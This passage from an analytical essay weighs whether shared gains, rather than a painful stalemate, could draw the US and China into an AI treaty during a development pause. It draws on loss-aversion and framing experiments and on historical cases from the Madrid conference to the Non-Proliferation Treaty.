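Another reply is that a pause brings its own pain, because companies lose revenue, each government suspects the other of cheating, and states outside the agreement catch up. If these problems raise the cost of the pause from 2 to 5, the required gain falls from 22.5 to about 14.1. But fear of cheating also makes each side doubt that it will receive the promised gain. If p falls from 0.8 to 0.5 at the same time, the required gain stays at 22.5 despite the extra pain.

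Verification could reduce the fear, but inspectors may see things a state needs to hide. Katzke and Futerman think this problem is manageable for superintelligence, because the largest training centres are conspicuous and states can keep them separate from military computers. They concede that limits would be harder to monitor if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites.

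The pain of a pause also differs from a hurting stalemate because a government that dislikes a pause can resume development, whereas Zartman's parties cannot escape by escalating. Lost revenue and the progress of outsiders are reasons to replace the pause with a better agreement, but they are equally good reasons to abandon it. They push towards a treaty only if both governments expect a return to the race to hurt them more than the pause does, and if the treaty would relieve the losses that make the pause hard to bear.

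## Experiments and statistical studies of offers and losses

The factor L in the acceptance condition stands for loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. It is part of prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choices. Zartman cites the theory to explain why attractive outcomes have so rarely opened negotiations, and he later found in a review of failed talks that threats of loss worked better than inducements. If this holds generally, a pause removes the stronger motive, the threat of loss, and shared gains would have to be unusually large to make up for it.

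### How much more losses weigh

The usual value of L, 2.25, comes from a 1992 experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between lotteries with no real money at stake. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) provides much better evidence. It combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10.

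Typical estimates are somewhat lower than the average, which a few very high ones raise. In an earlier version of the same study, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported a median of 1.69. They also described a narrower analysis by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues, who fitted a single model to the raw data from 17 articles and got only 1.31.

These differences affect which treaty offers would succeed. For a government in a verified joint pause, with the same assumed costs as before, the gain must exceed ten times L, which is 22.5 on the old estimate, about 19.6 on the new one and 13.1 on Walasek's. An offer worth 15 would succeed only on Walasek's estimate.

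Loss aversion also depends on circumstances. Walasek and Neil Stewart observed it when possible gains ran up to $40 and possible losses up to $20, but it disappeared when gains and losses covered the same range. Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for small amounts in five studies with 2,001 participants, according to FORRT's *Moderating Loss Aversion*, an entry in an atlas of replications. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) pooled 812 estimates of how people take risks and found that the estimates vary systematically with how researchers elicit them. So nobody can take one value of L from the laboratory and apply it to a government.

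Choices between lotteries also don't establish that a threatened loss motivates people better than a promised gain of the same size. Economists have tested this more directly with pay contracts. Under a gain contract, workers earn a bonus for good performance, while under a loss contract they start with the bonus and forfeit it if they fall short. *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts* (2022) found that most workers preferred the gain contract, and that the loss contract detectably raised productivity only among the roughly 20 percent who preferred it. *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating* (Zeif and Yechiam, 2025) followed up reports that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to obtain an equal gain, and found evidence of no difference. These incentives are small and everyday, but prospect theory should apply most easily to such cases.

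Even strong loss aversion does not always favour threats. The concession a treaty requires is also a loss, so once a pause has made the status quo comfortable, loss aversion makes a government more reluctant to sign.

### The same bargain as a gain or a loss

Whether people see an outcome as a loss depends on what they compare it with, and they tend to accept a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. Neale and Bazerman (1992), in *Negotiating Rationally*, describe an executive at a company that expects to close three plants and cut 6,000 jobs. One rescue plan is certain to save one plant and 2,000 jobs. The other has a one-third chance of saving all the plants and jobs and a two-thirds chance of saving none. About 76 percent of managers chose the certain plan when the descriptions mentioned the jobs saved, but only about 22 percent did when descriptions of the same plans mentioned the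 jobs lost.

Holding out for a better offer is riskier than accepting the current one, so negotiators who see a deal as a loss should hold out more often. Neale and Bazerman tested this in 1985 with a simulated labour dispute over five issues. They told half the negotiators that any concession from their opening offer was a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract was a gain. Negotiators given the loss frame conceded less and reached fewer agreements. Those given the gain frame also thought the results were fairer.

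Bazerman, Magliozzi and Neale found a similar effect in a simulated market in *Integrative Bargaining in a Competitive Market* (1983, journal version 1985). Buyers and sellers could deal with as many partners as they liked in a fixed time. In the sort of problem they used, a refrigerator wholesaler negotiates an $8,000 sale, and the buyer wants the wholesaler to cover $2,000 of expenses. Some participants tried to maximise net profit and others tried to minimise expenses, an equivalent goal. Those who thought about profit conceded more, completed more transactions and made more money overall, but earned less on each transaction.

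That last result complicates the case for presenting an AI treaty as an opportunity. The traders made up for earning less per deal by closing more deals, but two governments negotiating a treaty have only one deal to make. Each government therefore has a reason to focus on its own losses while encouraging the other to think about gains.

This tactic can backfire. In De Dreu's *Gain and loss frames in bilateral negotiation* (1993), participants played the seller for six rounds against a buyer that was really a computer program. When the buyer's messages described its concessions as losses rather than reduced gains, the sellers demanded more and began to talk about their own losses. De Dreu thinks people pick up their opponent's frame. They also think an opponent is cooperative if it accepts losses, and respond by asking for more. In *Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation* (1994), an experiment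 with 107 undergraduates, participants again saw such an opponent as more cooperative. A government that complains loudly about what it would lose under a treaty may therefore lead its rival to demand more.

American and Chinese participants seem to react to losses in similar ways. *Gain and loss ultimatums* compared them, along with Japanese participants, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both worse off. In all three countries, people demanded more when dividing a loss than when dividing a gain, but proposers also offered more. Losses can thus make people harder to satisfy without preventing a deal, provided that the other side anticipates their higher demands.

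These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of loss. In the framing experiments, thinking about the concessions in a deal made agreement harder. Zartman's threatened losses come from having no deal, so thinking about them should make agreement easier. Neale and Bazerman advise a mediator to get each side to see the settlement as a gain while emphasising what it could lose if the dispute continues. They recommend meeting the sides separately, because a comparison that makes the deal look like a gain to one side will often make it look like a loss to the other.

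A pause could make a treaty's terms less attractive to both governments. Inspections and limits on computing power might seem a small sacrifice for safety during an unrestrained race, but they look like a loss of freedom once there is a pause that either government can end when it likes. The treaty's supporters would then have to keep reminding both governments that the race might resume.

### Giving up what one already has

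Owning something can also make people value it more. Neale and Bazerman describe an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler with coffee mugs worth about $5. People who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Others who could buy one valued it at $2.88, and those who chose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. If governments behave similarly, a state with a lead in AI may want more for giving it up than its rival would offer, and each may think the other's position unreasonable.

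*Give and take frames in shared resource negotiations* reports three experiments, the last of them preregistered and with real incentives, in which people negotiated over resources that they would partly own together. They reached worse joint agreements when they had to contribute their own benefits to a common pool than when they divided benefits that were already in it. Two governments might likewise find it easier to agree on how to share the output of a new joint laboratory than on which existing chips and models each must hand over to it. However, somebody has to contribute to the pool before it can be divided, and this framing works only for resources that neither side yet regards as its own.

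### Reasons to start negotiating

The participants in all these experiments were already negotiating, so the experiments help to explain how negotiations conclude but give little evidence about what leads parties to start them.

De Dreu (2014) lists three reasons to start negotiating: to escape a hurting stalemate, to avoid an impending catastrophe, or to realise a mutually enticing opportunity. His example of a stalemate is the conflict between the Irish Republican Army and the British government. For the catastrophe, he cites the 1984 trade talks between the Soviet Union and the United States, held after a Soviet drought and crop failure. For the opportunity, he imagines a landowner in an expensive part of town who meets the owner of a luxury hotel chain.

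De Dreu goes further than Zartman by treating attraction as a reason to negotiate in its own right. But he only illustrates the three reasons and does not compare their strength, and his example of an enticing opportunity involves two business people who have no quarrel. The grain talks may be a better guide to AI, because they show that two sides can negotiate for different reasons. The Soviets faced a catastrophe, a looming shortage, while the Americans saw an opportunity to sell grain.

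An experiment could compare how well losses and shared gains motivate people to negotiate. Researchers could give pairs of participants a dispute and let them pay a small fee to open talks. Some pairs would lose money each round without an agreement, while others would lose nothing but could earn an equal amount by agreeing. If the second group opened talks as often as the first, the prospect of gain would seem to be a substitute for pain, at least among individuals.

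De Dreu's review also gives a reason to negotiate during a pause. The best agreements are what psychologists call integrative: they create value for both sides, often because each gives way on what matters less to it. Negotiators often miss such trades because they assume the other side wants exactly what they want. De Dreu concludes that mutual respect and a lack of pressure help people find them. In a meta-analysis he summarises, negotiators did best when they cared about both their own results and the other side's. A good alternative to the deal was one of the things that strengthened their concern for their own results.

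This is in tension with ripeness theory. A comfortable pause weakens the motive to negotiate, but it may make those who do negotiate more likely to design something both governments want. Zartman's account allows for this, since he expects negotiators to create the enticing opportunity during the talks. He also notes that parties under pressure tend to think worse of their opponent and use that to justify resisting. A pause might therefore be most useful if it started after talks had begun.

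### When the offer comes from a rival

The social psychologist Lee Ross and his colleagues identified an obstacle they called reactive devaluation, in which people value an offer less because an adversary made it. In the 1980s they asked American pedestrians about a proposal for deep cuts in both superpowers' nuclear arsenals. The proposal was seen as even-handed or favourable to the United States by 90 percent of people when it was attributed to Ronald Reagan, 80 percent when it was attributed to unnamed policy analysts, and 44 percent when it was attributed to Mikhail Gorbachev. Ross and other colleagues later found that Jewish Israelis rated a real Israeli peace proposal less favourably when they believed it was Palestinian.

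Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Gorbachev's support for a plan was evidence that its terms suited Moscow, and an American who knew nothing else about the plan could sensibly take that into account. This defense is weaker for the Israeli result if the respondents could read the terms for themselves. De Dreu describes a related mistake in which negotiators underestimate how much the other side gives up by making a concession. They therefore see no need to make one in return, and the exchange of concessions on which Zartman's way out depends never starts.

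For AI, this means a benefit may be worth much less to the recipient than to the state offering it. Chinese officials might see access to American models as a way to make China dependent, and American officials might see a Chinese offer of joint research as a way to acquire their methods. If suspicion lowers an offer's perceived value by a quarter, the gain needed during a pause rises from about 19.6 to about 26.

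In the arms control study, the proposal lost far less support when it came from neutral analysts than when it came from Gorbachev, so an international body or a joint group of scientists might be a better author for an AI proposal than either government. The parties could also choose from several packages, which would make the result partly their own. But they would still know who would deliver the benefit, and a government that distrusts its rival's motives has good reason to ask whether the rival could cut off the supply.

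### From students to governments

Much of this evidence comes from students or managers who bargained over small or imaginary sums, but it still has some bearing on states. De Dreu reports that political scientists who analysed negotiations among diplomats also found framing effects, and he concludes that a loss frame makes settlement harder for experienced professionals as well as novices. Small stakes may even lead researchers to underestimate loss aversion, if Zeif and Yechiam are right that it is absent for small amounts.

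Experiments that vary only the frame may be a poor guide to how much a treaty's presentation would matter. Experimenters assign a frame to each participant and keep everything else the same, whereas ministers, generals and companies argue about whether a treaty is a gain or a loss. Real negotiations also always combine several influences. *Determinants of Compromising Behavior in Negotiation* (1993), a meta-analysis of bargaining experiments, found stronger effects in a simulation that combined several of the same influences than in the experiments themselves. Experience can also change how people bargain. Traders in the refrigerator market found more mutually beneficial deals as they gained practice, though treaty negotiators have far fewer chances to learn.

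Laboratory experiments can therefore show that a mechanism exists and in which direction it works. Researchers have to study what governments have done to learn whether threats or offers work better on them.

### Counting sanctions and inducements

Economic sanctions are the easiest threats to count. The economist Gary Hufbauer and colleagues assembled the best-known data set, which covers about 200 episodes since the First World War, and classed roughly a third as at least partly successful. The political scientist Robert Pape disputed an earlier edition, which listed 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40 and argued that in many of the others, either military force had settled the dispute or the target had never made the concession. This disagreement about what counts as success makes it hard to compare sanctions with anything else.

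A success rate can also mislead because when a threat works, sanctions are often never imposed. Suppose 100 governments consider building nuclear weapons, and fear of sanctions stops 60 of them. The other 40 go ahead and suffer sanctions, which stop four. A data set of imposed sanctions would show a 10 percent success rate, although the policy stopped 64 of the 100 governments.

Since the late 1970s, when the United States made its threats credible through legislation, sanctions have mostly failed to halt nuclear programmes already under way. But in a statistical study of countries between 1950 and 2000, Nicholas Miller found that the threat of sanctions deterred states that depended on the United States from starting a programme, so sanctions fell mainly on isolated governments. This supports Zartman's view that threatened losses are powerful, but only where one state depends heavily on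 another. The United States and China can hurt each other, but neither depends on the other for its security as South Korea or Taiwan depended on the United States.

Inducements raise different problems. Rewards will look more effective than they are if governments offer them mainly to states already inclined to accept, and less effective if governments offer them only after sanctions have failed, because those are the hardest cases. Governments also combine rewards with sanctions, as they did in the conflicts Zartman reviewed, so a success in such a case can't be credited to either alone.

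The same difficulty affects any statistical test of what leads states to negotiate. Casualty figures and the length of a war at least approximate a hurting stalemate, but an attractive offer is harder to observe, especially if it was private and the other side refused it. A fair test would need to include disputes in which nobody negotiated, with evidence of the terms on offer in every case. Otherwise, a finding that pressure usually comes before negotiation might only reflect that states in serious conflicts threaten each other far more often than they make generous offers.

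## Peace negotiations said to have been drawn by gains

Historians can often recover details that a data set misses, such as the terms on offer and the pressures on each side when it accepted or refused them. To separate the effect of gains from the effect of pain in a particular negotiation, it helps to ask whether the parties were also in a painful deadlock, who supplied the gain, whether the parties could get it only by agreeing, and whether the settlement lasted.

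### Madrid

The Madrid peace conference on the Middle East is the only case Zartman names with any confidence in which the prospect of gains drew parties into talks. He dates it to 1992, but it ran from 30 October to 4 November 1991, according to the Office of the Historian's *The Madrid Conference, 1991*. It was the first time all the parties to the Arab-Israeli conflict had met for direct negotiations. The joint American and Soviet invitation, reproduced in Brookings' *Appendix N* (2016), offered "the hope of a lasting peace".

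Most of the parties came for something narrower that they wanted from Washington. *When Bush Comes to Shove* (Shlaim, 1992) describes their motives. Syria had lost its Soviet patron and needed to reconcile with the remaining superpower. King Hussein of Jordan, who had angered the United States by associating with Iraq during the Gulf War, wanted economic aid to resume. Israel wanted $10 billion in American loan guarantees to help settle Jewish immigrants from the Soviet Union, but President George H. W. Bush withheld them. The American secretary of state, James Baker, promised the Palestinians substantive talks on an equal footing with Israel, which nobody had offered them before.

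This fits Zartman's suggestion that a persistent mediator can entice parties by offering them better relations with itself. But much of the enticement was also pressure. Baker told the Palestinians that attending was their only chance to stop Israel from absorbing the West Bank, and Shlaim writes that Bush "forced the Israelis to the negotiating table" by withholding the guarantees. The Palestinian uprising against Israeli rule had also lasted almost four years by then.

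The United States tied its offers mainly to attendance at the Madrid conference, and it got little more than attendance. According to the Office of the Historian, the parties kept to their traditional positions and did not negotiate seriously with each other. They held twelve rounds of talks in Washington, the last in January 1994. The Israeli settlement freeze and the end to the Arab boycott that Baker had promoted never happened, according to the Center for Israel Education. Since ripeness theory is about serious negotiations, the Madrid conference is weak evidence that the prospect of gains can start them.

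The agreements came from other talks. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) negotiated secretly near Oslo and signed a declaration of principles in September 1993, and Israel and Jordan made peace in October 1994. In Pruitt's account of Oslo, both sides feared a loss that only the other could help them avoid. Israel wanted to prevent another uprising and contain Hamas, the radical Islamic movement. The PLO had lost most of its funding and was afraid of being replaced by Hamas. By Pruitt's count, the Oslo settlement lasted seven years.

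### Borders and gas

Zartman's other possible case of attraction was border disputes that gave way to the prospect of joint development, but he named no specific disputes. Ecuador and Peru seem to fit. They settled their border in October 1998 and agreed on a $3 billion development plan for the region around it. However, they had fought a war there in 1995, so the pain of conflict may have motivated them as well as the prospect of development.

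A more recent case is the maritime boundary that Israel and Lebanon, still formally at war, agreed on in October 2022 through American mediation. Both claimed an area of 860 square kilometres with gas beneath it. Israel kept the Karish field, and Lebanon got the neighbouring Qana prospect but agreed to Israel receiving a share of revenue from the part on Israel's side of the boundary. The gain was gas under the seabed, so neither government had to trust the other to hand it over. In practice, the gain also depended on an agreement, because energy companies wanted a clear legal boundary before investing billions.

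Ismail (2025), in *The Lebanese–Israeli Maritime Agreement*, finds a hurting stalemate on both sides. Lebanon's economy had shrunk by more than 20 percent between 2019 and 2021, and its currency had lost about 90 percent of its value. The evidence for Israel is weaker. Its fragile coalition governments needed an economic success, but that is far from an unbearable deadlock.

The prospect of gas had not been enough for a deal ten years earlier. In 2012, the American mediator Frederic Hof proposed a line that would have given Lebanon 490 square kilometres and Israel 370, and both refused it. By 2022 Lebanon was desperate, the war in Ukraine had left Europe in need of gas, and the United States was offering sanctions relief and help with loans. From June to October, Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, also threatened Israel's gas production and risked all-out war if Israel exploited Karish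 unilaterally, as *Hezbollah's Coercion and Israel-Lebanon Maritime Deal* recounts. Lebanon also got better terms than Hof had offered. Because the pain, the gain and the terms all changed together, it is impossible to say which mattered most.

Israel began producing gas at Karish around the time of the signing, but the first well at Qana had no gas worth extracting. The boundary still outlasted the war that Israel and Hezbollah fought from October 2023 to November 2024.

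### Sinai II

In 1975 the United States paid Egypt and Israel, which had fought a devastating war in October 1973, to reach a limited agreement known as Sinai II. Zartman cites this as an example of a mediator adding to what is at stake until there is enough for both sides. Under the agreement, their second on disengagement in the Sinai, Israel gave up more of the territory it had occupied there, including the oilfields at Abu Rodeis and Ras Sudar.

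Some of the American compensation closely matched what Israel was losing. The oil fields would have supplied Israel with 4.5 million tons of oil in 1975. In the Office of the Historian's *Memoranda of Agreement*, the United States promised to consider the cost of replacing that oil when it set its annual aid request, and for five years to make oil available if Israel could not buy enough elsewhere. It also promised to ask Congress for money to raise Israel's oil reserves from six months' supply to a year's, and to view Israel's requests for advanced weapons sympathetically.

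President Gerald Ford then asked Congress for $740 million in economic support and $1.5 billion in military credits for Israel, and $750 million for Egypt, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Statement Proposing Legislation to Fund Security Assistance Programs* (1975). American aid to Israel had averaged about $102 million a year between 1966 and 1970, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Israel*. Aid had already jumped after the 1973 war, so Sinai II did not cause the whole increase.

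The United States had also applied pressure. When the talks collapsed in March 1975, Ford (1975) wrote to Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, that he had ordered an immediate reassessment of American policy, including relations with Israel. The United States suspended economic aid and reduced arms supplies, according to the Center for Israel Education. Seventy-six senators objected in a public letter, but diplomacy restarted in June and the two sides initialled an agreement on 1 September. Part of what Israel gained by agreeing was relief from a penalty the mediator had just imposed. The American offer was very generous compared with Israel's position in the summer of 1975, but rather less generous compared with its position a year earlier, before the penalty.

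Sinai II lasted until a full peace treaty replaced it in 1979, and that treaty has survived. Congress votes on aid every year, so both governments have always risked losing future aid if they broke the peace. But Egypt also recovered the whole of the Sinai under the treaty, so aid alone cannot explain why the peace has lasted.

### Cyprus and Macedonia

The European Union (EU) has used membership as a reward in two disputes, with very different results. In the first, one party could join without settling the dispute.

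Cyprus had been divided since 1974, when Turkey invaded after a coup backed by the military government in Athens. The Greek Cypriots ran the internationally recognised government in the south. In December 1999, EU leaders announced that a settlement would make it easier for Cyprus to join but would not be a precondition. A strict condition would have let Turkey block the Greek Cypriots' membership by blocking a settlement. On 24 April 2004, both communities voted on a plan by the United Nations secretary-general, Kofi Annan, for a federation. Cyprus was due to join the EU a week later whatever the result.

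About 76 percent of Greek Cypriot voters rejected the plan, while about 65 percent of Turkish Cypriots accepted it. EU law would not apply in the north without a settlement, so the Turkish Cypriots needed one to share fully in membership. The Greek Cypriots would join either way, so membership raised the value of the deal and the status quo equally for them and gave them no reason to accept the plan.

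The Greek Cypriots also objected to the plan itself, which allowed some Turkish troops and many settlers from Turkey to stay and limited refugees' right to recover their property. Making EU membership conditional on a settlement might not have won over the quarter of the electorate that the plan needed. But President Tassos Papadopoulos, who urged voters to reject the plan, suggested that Cyprus could get better terms once it was inside the EU. That argument would have made no sense if membership had depended on a settlement.

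The deadlock was also not painful enough to make up for the missing condition. The south was prosperous and the ceasefire line was mostly quiet. After the vote, the EU promised to end the economic isolation of the Turkish Cypriots and set aside €259 million in aid. The aid programme went ahead, but the EU never adopted the rules it had proposed for direct trade with the north, because Cyprus, as a member, opposed them. The Turkish Cypriots thus received much less than the Greek Cypriots, who had voted against the settlement, and the island is still divided.

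Macedonia had to settle a dispute with Greece over its name before it could join NATO or the EU. Greece regarded the name as a claim on the Greek region of Macedonia and its history. It blocked Macedonia's invitation to join NATO in 2008 and then the start of its EU accession talks. Under the Prespa Agreement of June 2018, the country became North Macedonia and Greece agreed to lift its objections.

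The Macedonian government named the reward in the referendum question, which asked voters whether they supported EU and NATO membership by accepting the agreement with Greece. On 30 September 2018, about 91 percent of those who voted said yes. But opponents had called for a boycott, and turnout was about 37 percent, short of the 50 percent required for a valid result. Parliament still changed the constitution in January 2019, with 81 of its 120 votes, one more than it needed. The Greek parliament approved the agreement two weeks later by 153 votes to 146.

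The Prespa agreement is probably the best example of gains drawing states into a settlement. Nobody was fighting, Greece could have lived with the dispute indefinitely, and each side gained something it wanted. Exclusion from NATO and the EU hurt Macedonia, but calling that a hurting stalemate would stretch the term to cover any benefit a country lacks. Yet NATO had made the same offer in 2008, when it said it would invite Macedonia once the two countries settled their dispute over its name. Macedonia's government spent most of the next decade promoting a nationalist history that Greece found provocative, and serious progress began only after that government fell in 2017. The offer apparently had not enticed the earlier leaders as it did their successors.

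North Macedonia joined NATO in March 2020, but the other part of the reward, progress towards EU membership, has been repeatedly delayed. France blocked the opening of accession talks in October 2019, and Bulgaria blocked them in 2020 over its own dispute with North Macedonia about history and language. The talks formally opened in July 2022, but the EU made further progress depend on a constitutional amendment recognising the country's Bulgarian minority, which parliament had still not passed at the end of 2025. The party that had opposed the Prespa Agreement returned to power in 2024 but did not withdraw from the agreement.

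Greece kept its promise to lift its own veto, but could not promise anything on behalf of France or Bulgaria. An American president who offered China access to AI technology would have a similar problem if Congress or the companies that own the technology could later block that access.

### The Indus Waters Treaty

India and Pakistan came closer to sharing a resource, with the help of much foreign money. The partition of British India in 1947 had divided the irrigation system of the Indus basin, and in April 1948 India shut off water to several canals in Pakistan. The dispute was painful for Pakistan because it depended on rivers that India could interrupt. India had less to fear, but wanted to build irrigation works without a continuing dispute over the water.

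In 1951 David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, proposed that India and Pakistan develop the Indus basin jointly. The World Bank mediated, but the two sides could not agree on a joint plan. The treaty they signed in September 1960 instead gave India the three eastern rivers and left Pakistan most of the water in the three western ones.

Pakistan then had to replace the water it had been using from the eastern rivers. Foreign governments and the Bank provided most of a fund of almost $900 million for new dams and canals in Pakistan, and India contributed about £62 million. Without that money, Pakistan could hardly have accepted the division. The gain was conditional on the treaty, and it was fairly easy to verify because the donors paid for specific construction projects.

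The treaty survived wars in 1965 and 1971, and both countries continued to observe it for more than forty years after the main works were finished in the late 1970s. This does not fit well with Pruitt's warning that a benefit stops being a reason to comply once it has been delivered in full. The likely explanation is that the construction money was a smaller gain than each country's use of its rivers, which continued year after year as long as the other complied.

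On 23 April 2025, the day after gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India suspended the treaty until Pakistan credibly ended its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any involvement in the attack. A ceasefire ended four days of fighting in May but did not restore the treaty. The treaty has no clause that allows one side to suspend it, and in June a court of arbitration ruled that the suspension did not remove the court's authority over disputes. India rejected the ruling, and its home minister, Amit Shah, said India would never restore the treaty. It was still suspended at the end of 2025.

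India's complaint was about terrorism, which the treaty did not cover. The negotiators had settled the water dispute by keeping it separate from Kashmir and other disputes. That probably made agreement possible, but it also meant that a crisis over another issue could destroy a treaty that still met both countries' need for water. An AI treaty that left aside the rest of the US-China rivalry would have the same weakness.

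### The Kerry talks

The Israeli–Palestinian talks that US Secretary of State John Kerry mediated from July 2013 to April 2014 failed despite offers of conditional gains. Kerry promoted a plan for $4 billion of investment in the Palestinian economy. In December 2013 the EU promised both sides an unprecedented package of political, economic and security support if they reached a final peace agreement.

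Ramsbotham and Schiff (2018), in *When Formal Negotiations Fail*, asked why. The War Prevention Initiative, which summarises their study, reports that they applied four theories:

- By the standard of ripeness theory, the parties had neither a hurting stalemate nor a way out. Israel preferred the status quo to the proposed two-state solution, the Palestinians preferred to put pressure on Israel through international institutions, and neither believed that the other was serious.
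- In Zartman's push and pull model, no formula could have served as an enticing opportunity, since both sides had alternatives they liked better.
- Neither side had the broad central coalition that Pruitt's theory requires. The Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, was politically weak and faced a split with Hamas, while Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, could have lost his coalition by conceding too much.
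- Principled negotiation, Roger Fisher and William Ury's method, tells negotiators to separate the people from the problem, focus on interests, invent options for mutual gain and judge them by objective criteria. The parties were not ready to do any of this.

Kerry made things worse by setting an over-ambitious timetable and appearing to favour one side. Leaders on each side also saw the other side's actions during the talks as coercion and sabotage, according to Kriesberg (2015) in *Constructive Negotiations in Contentious Contexts*.

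All four theories fit the failure, so the case is no basis for choosing between them. It also cannot settle whether pain or attraction matters more, because both were missing. It does show that large outside rewards can fail when leaders prefer their alternatives. The parties were divided over land, security, Jerusalem and the future of refugees, and money was a poor substitute for these.

A generous offer may even do harm. *The Hurting Way Out* (Görzig and Hofmann, 2016) argues that the better the terms, the harder excluded factions will fight them, because whoever signs a popular peace gains power over its rivals. Its main example is the offer that Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert made to Abbas in 2008, which Abbas neither accepted nor refused. Hamas had no part in the talks and strong reason to undermine them, and it could read the offer as a sign that Israel would yield more. The argument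 is plausible, but Abbas's hesitation has a simpler explanation. Olmert was under investigation for corruption and about to leave office, so Abbas had reason to doubt that he could carry out the offer.

### When fair terms failed

Zartman's *Ripeness revisited* gives further examples of fair terms that parties refused while in comfortable stalemates: federation in Cyprus, autonomy in Karabakh, the terms negotiated in Sri Lanka in 2003, and reforms that the Lebanese had discussed since 1975.

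A comfortable stalemate can end when the balance of power shifts, as it did in Karabakh. Armenians held the territory for 26 years after the 1994 ceasefire and had little reason to compromise. Azerbaijan used those years to build a stronger army, retook much of the area in 2020 and seized the rest in 2023, after which almost the entire Armenian population fled.

Zartman does not think comfort explains every failure. Some leaders, such as Jonas Savimbi in Angola, were spoilers. Some movements were too disorganised to know what they wanted. Renamo, the rebel movement in Mozambique, could not negotiate properly until it had held a party congress. Mediators often gave up too soon or were satisfied with a ceasefire. These explanations overlap, and the review is too brief to weigh them against each other. Zartman also, oddly, counts southern Sudan's autonomy between 1973 and 1983 among the rejected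 formulas, although both sides had accepted it and it kept the peace until the government dismantled it.

He also observes that a settlement has to cover more the longer the parties wait. New grievances build up, such as those over Turkish settlers in Cyprus, and a conflict that a few specific reforms could once have ended comes to need a new constitution and a large aid programme. Similarly, each year of racing on AI could add data centres, military uses and companies with a stake in the outcome, which a treaty would then have to deal with. A pause would limit this growth and so help keep a settlement within reach, but it would also make one less urgent.

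### What selected cases can show

The table sets out the answers to the four questions for the main cases.

| Case | Painful deadlock? | Who supplied the gain? | Conditional on agreement? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, 1991 | Partly | United States | Mostly on attending | Talks stalled; other channels produced agreements |
| Israel–Lebanon boundary, 2022 | Yes for Lebanon, doubtful for Israel | The gas field, with American incentives | Yes | Still in force after the 2023–24 war |
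| Sinai II, 1975 | Yes | United States | Yes | Led to the 1979 peace treaty |
| Cyprus, 2004 | No | EU | Only for Turkish Cypriots | Rejected |
| Prespa, 2018 | No, unless exclusion counts | Greece, NATO and the EU | Yes | In force; EU membership stalled |
| Indus, 1960 | Yes for Pakistan, mild for India | Foreign donors, India and the rivers | Yes | Observed for 65 years, then suspended |
| Kerry talks, 2013–14 | No | United States and EU | Partly | Failed |

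The table is weak evidence that conditional gains work. Every agreement in it came with one, but the cases were included because somebody thought that gains had mattered. Faure (2012) notes in *Unfinished Business* that most studies of international negotiation examine successful talks. All three of the conflicts Pruitt compared had also ended in negotiated settlements. Suppose governments made 50 generous offers in disputes without a painful deadlock, and five succeeded. A historian who studied those five would find an attractive offer behind each and could easily miss the 45 that failed, some of which were recorded only in a foreign ministry's files.

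A few cases can still test a claim that something is necessary. Prespa comes close to refuting the claim that serious talks always need a hurting stalemate. The claim that a lasting settlement needs attraction is harder to test this way. The Korean armistice of 1953 has held for more than seventy years with very little to entice either side, but Zartman could answer that it only suspended the conflict, while his Proposition 6 is about ending conflicts.

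The most informative comparisons hold the offer roughly constant while something else changes. The two communities in Cyprus voted on the same plan on the same day, and only the one that needed a settlement to enjoy EU membership accepted it. They differed in other ways too, but this is still the best evidence here that a gain has to be conditional. NATO made Macedonia the same offer in 2008 and 2018, but the government in Skopje changed in between. For AI, a similar test would be whether a government's answer to a fixed proposal changes when a pause begins, when its leaders change, or when it learns that it can have the benefits without signing.

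## Treaties that offered benefits in return for restraint

Agreements in which states gave up a technology or practice are closer precedents for an AI treaty than peace settlements. The negotiators of those agreements had to decide what a state should receive for not building something, and how to stop it from taking the reward and building it anyway.

### Nuclear power in place of nuclear weapons

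In a speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful uses. Under this policy, known as Atoms for Peace, the United States trained foreign scientists and supplied dozens of countries with research reactors and fuel. Recipients promised to use this help only for peaceful purposes, but they did not have to renounce nuclear weapons altogether.

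The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in July 1968, added that condition more than fourteen years after Eisenhower's offer. Members without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises their right to civilian nuclear energy and commits all members to exchange equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.

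Article IV probably mattered mainly because it made the concession look smaller. West Germany, Japan and Italy had growing nuclear industries and feared that the treaty would handicap them against competitors in nuclear-armed states. Article IV reduced that fear by guaranteeing a right to civilian technology. American pressure also helped. South Korea ratified the treaty in 1975 while it was trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, which can be used in bombs. It cancelled the purchase early in 1976, after the United States warned that their alliance was at risk.

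Countries outside the treaty could obtain much of what Article IV promised. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil, a non-member, reactors and the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium. The main suppliers did not agree until 1992 to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspection, so for more than twenty years the benefit depended only loosely on joining. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from this rule.

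About 190 states have joined the NPT, and nine states have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. But Article IV did not restrain the two main rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union. They wrote most of the treaty, which let them keep their weapons and required them only to negotiate about disarmament. They cooperated because both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries, and Moscow was especially worried about West Germany. France and China, which already had the bomb, stayed out until 1992.

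### India's 1974 test

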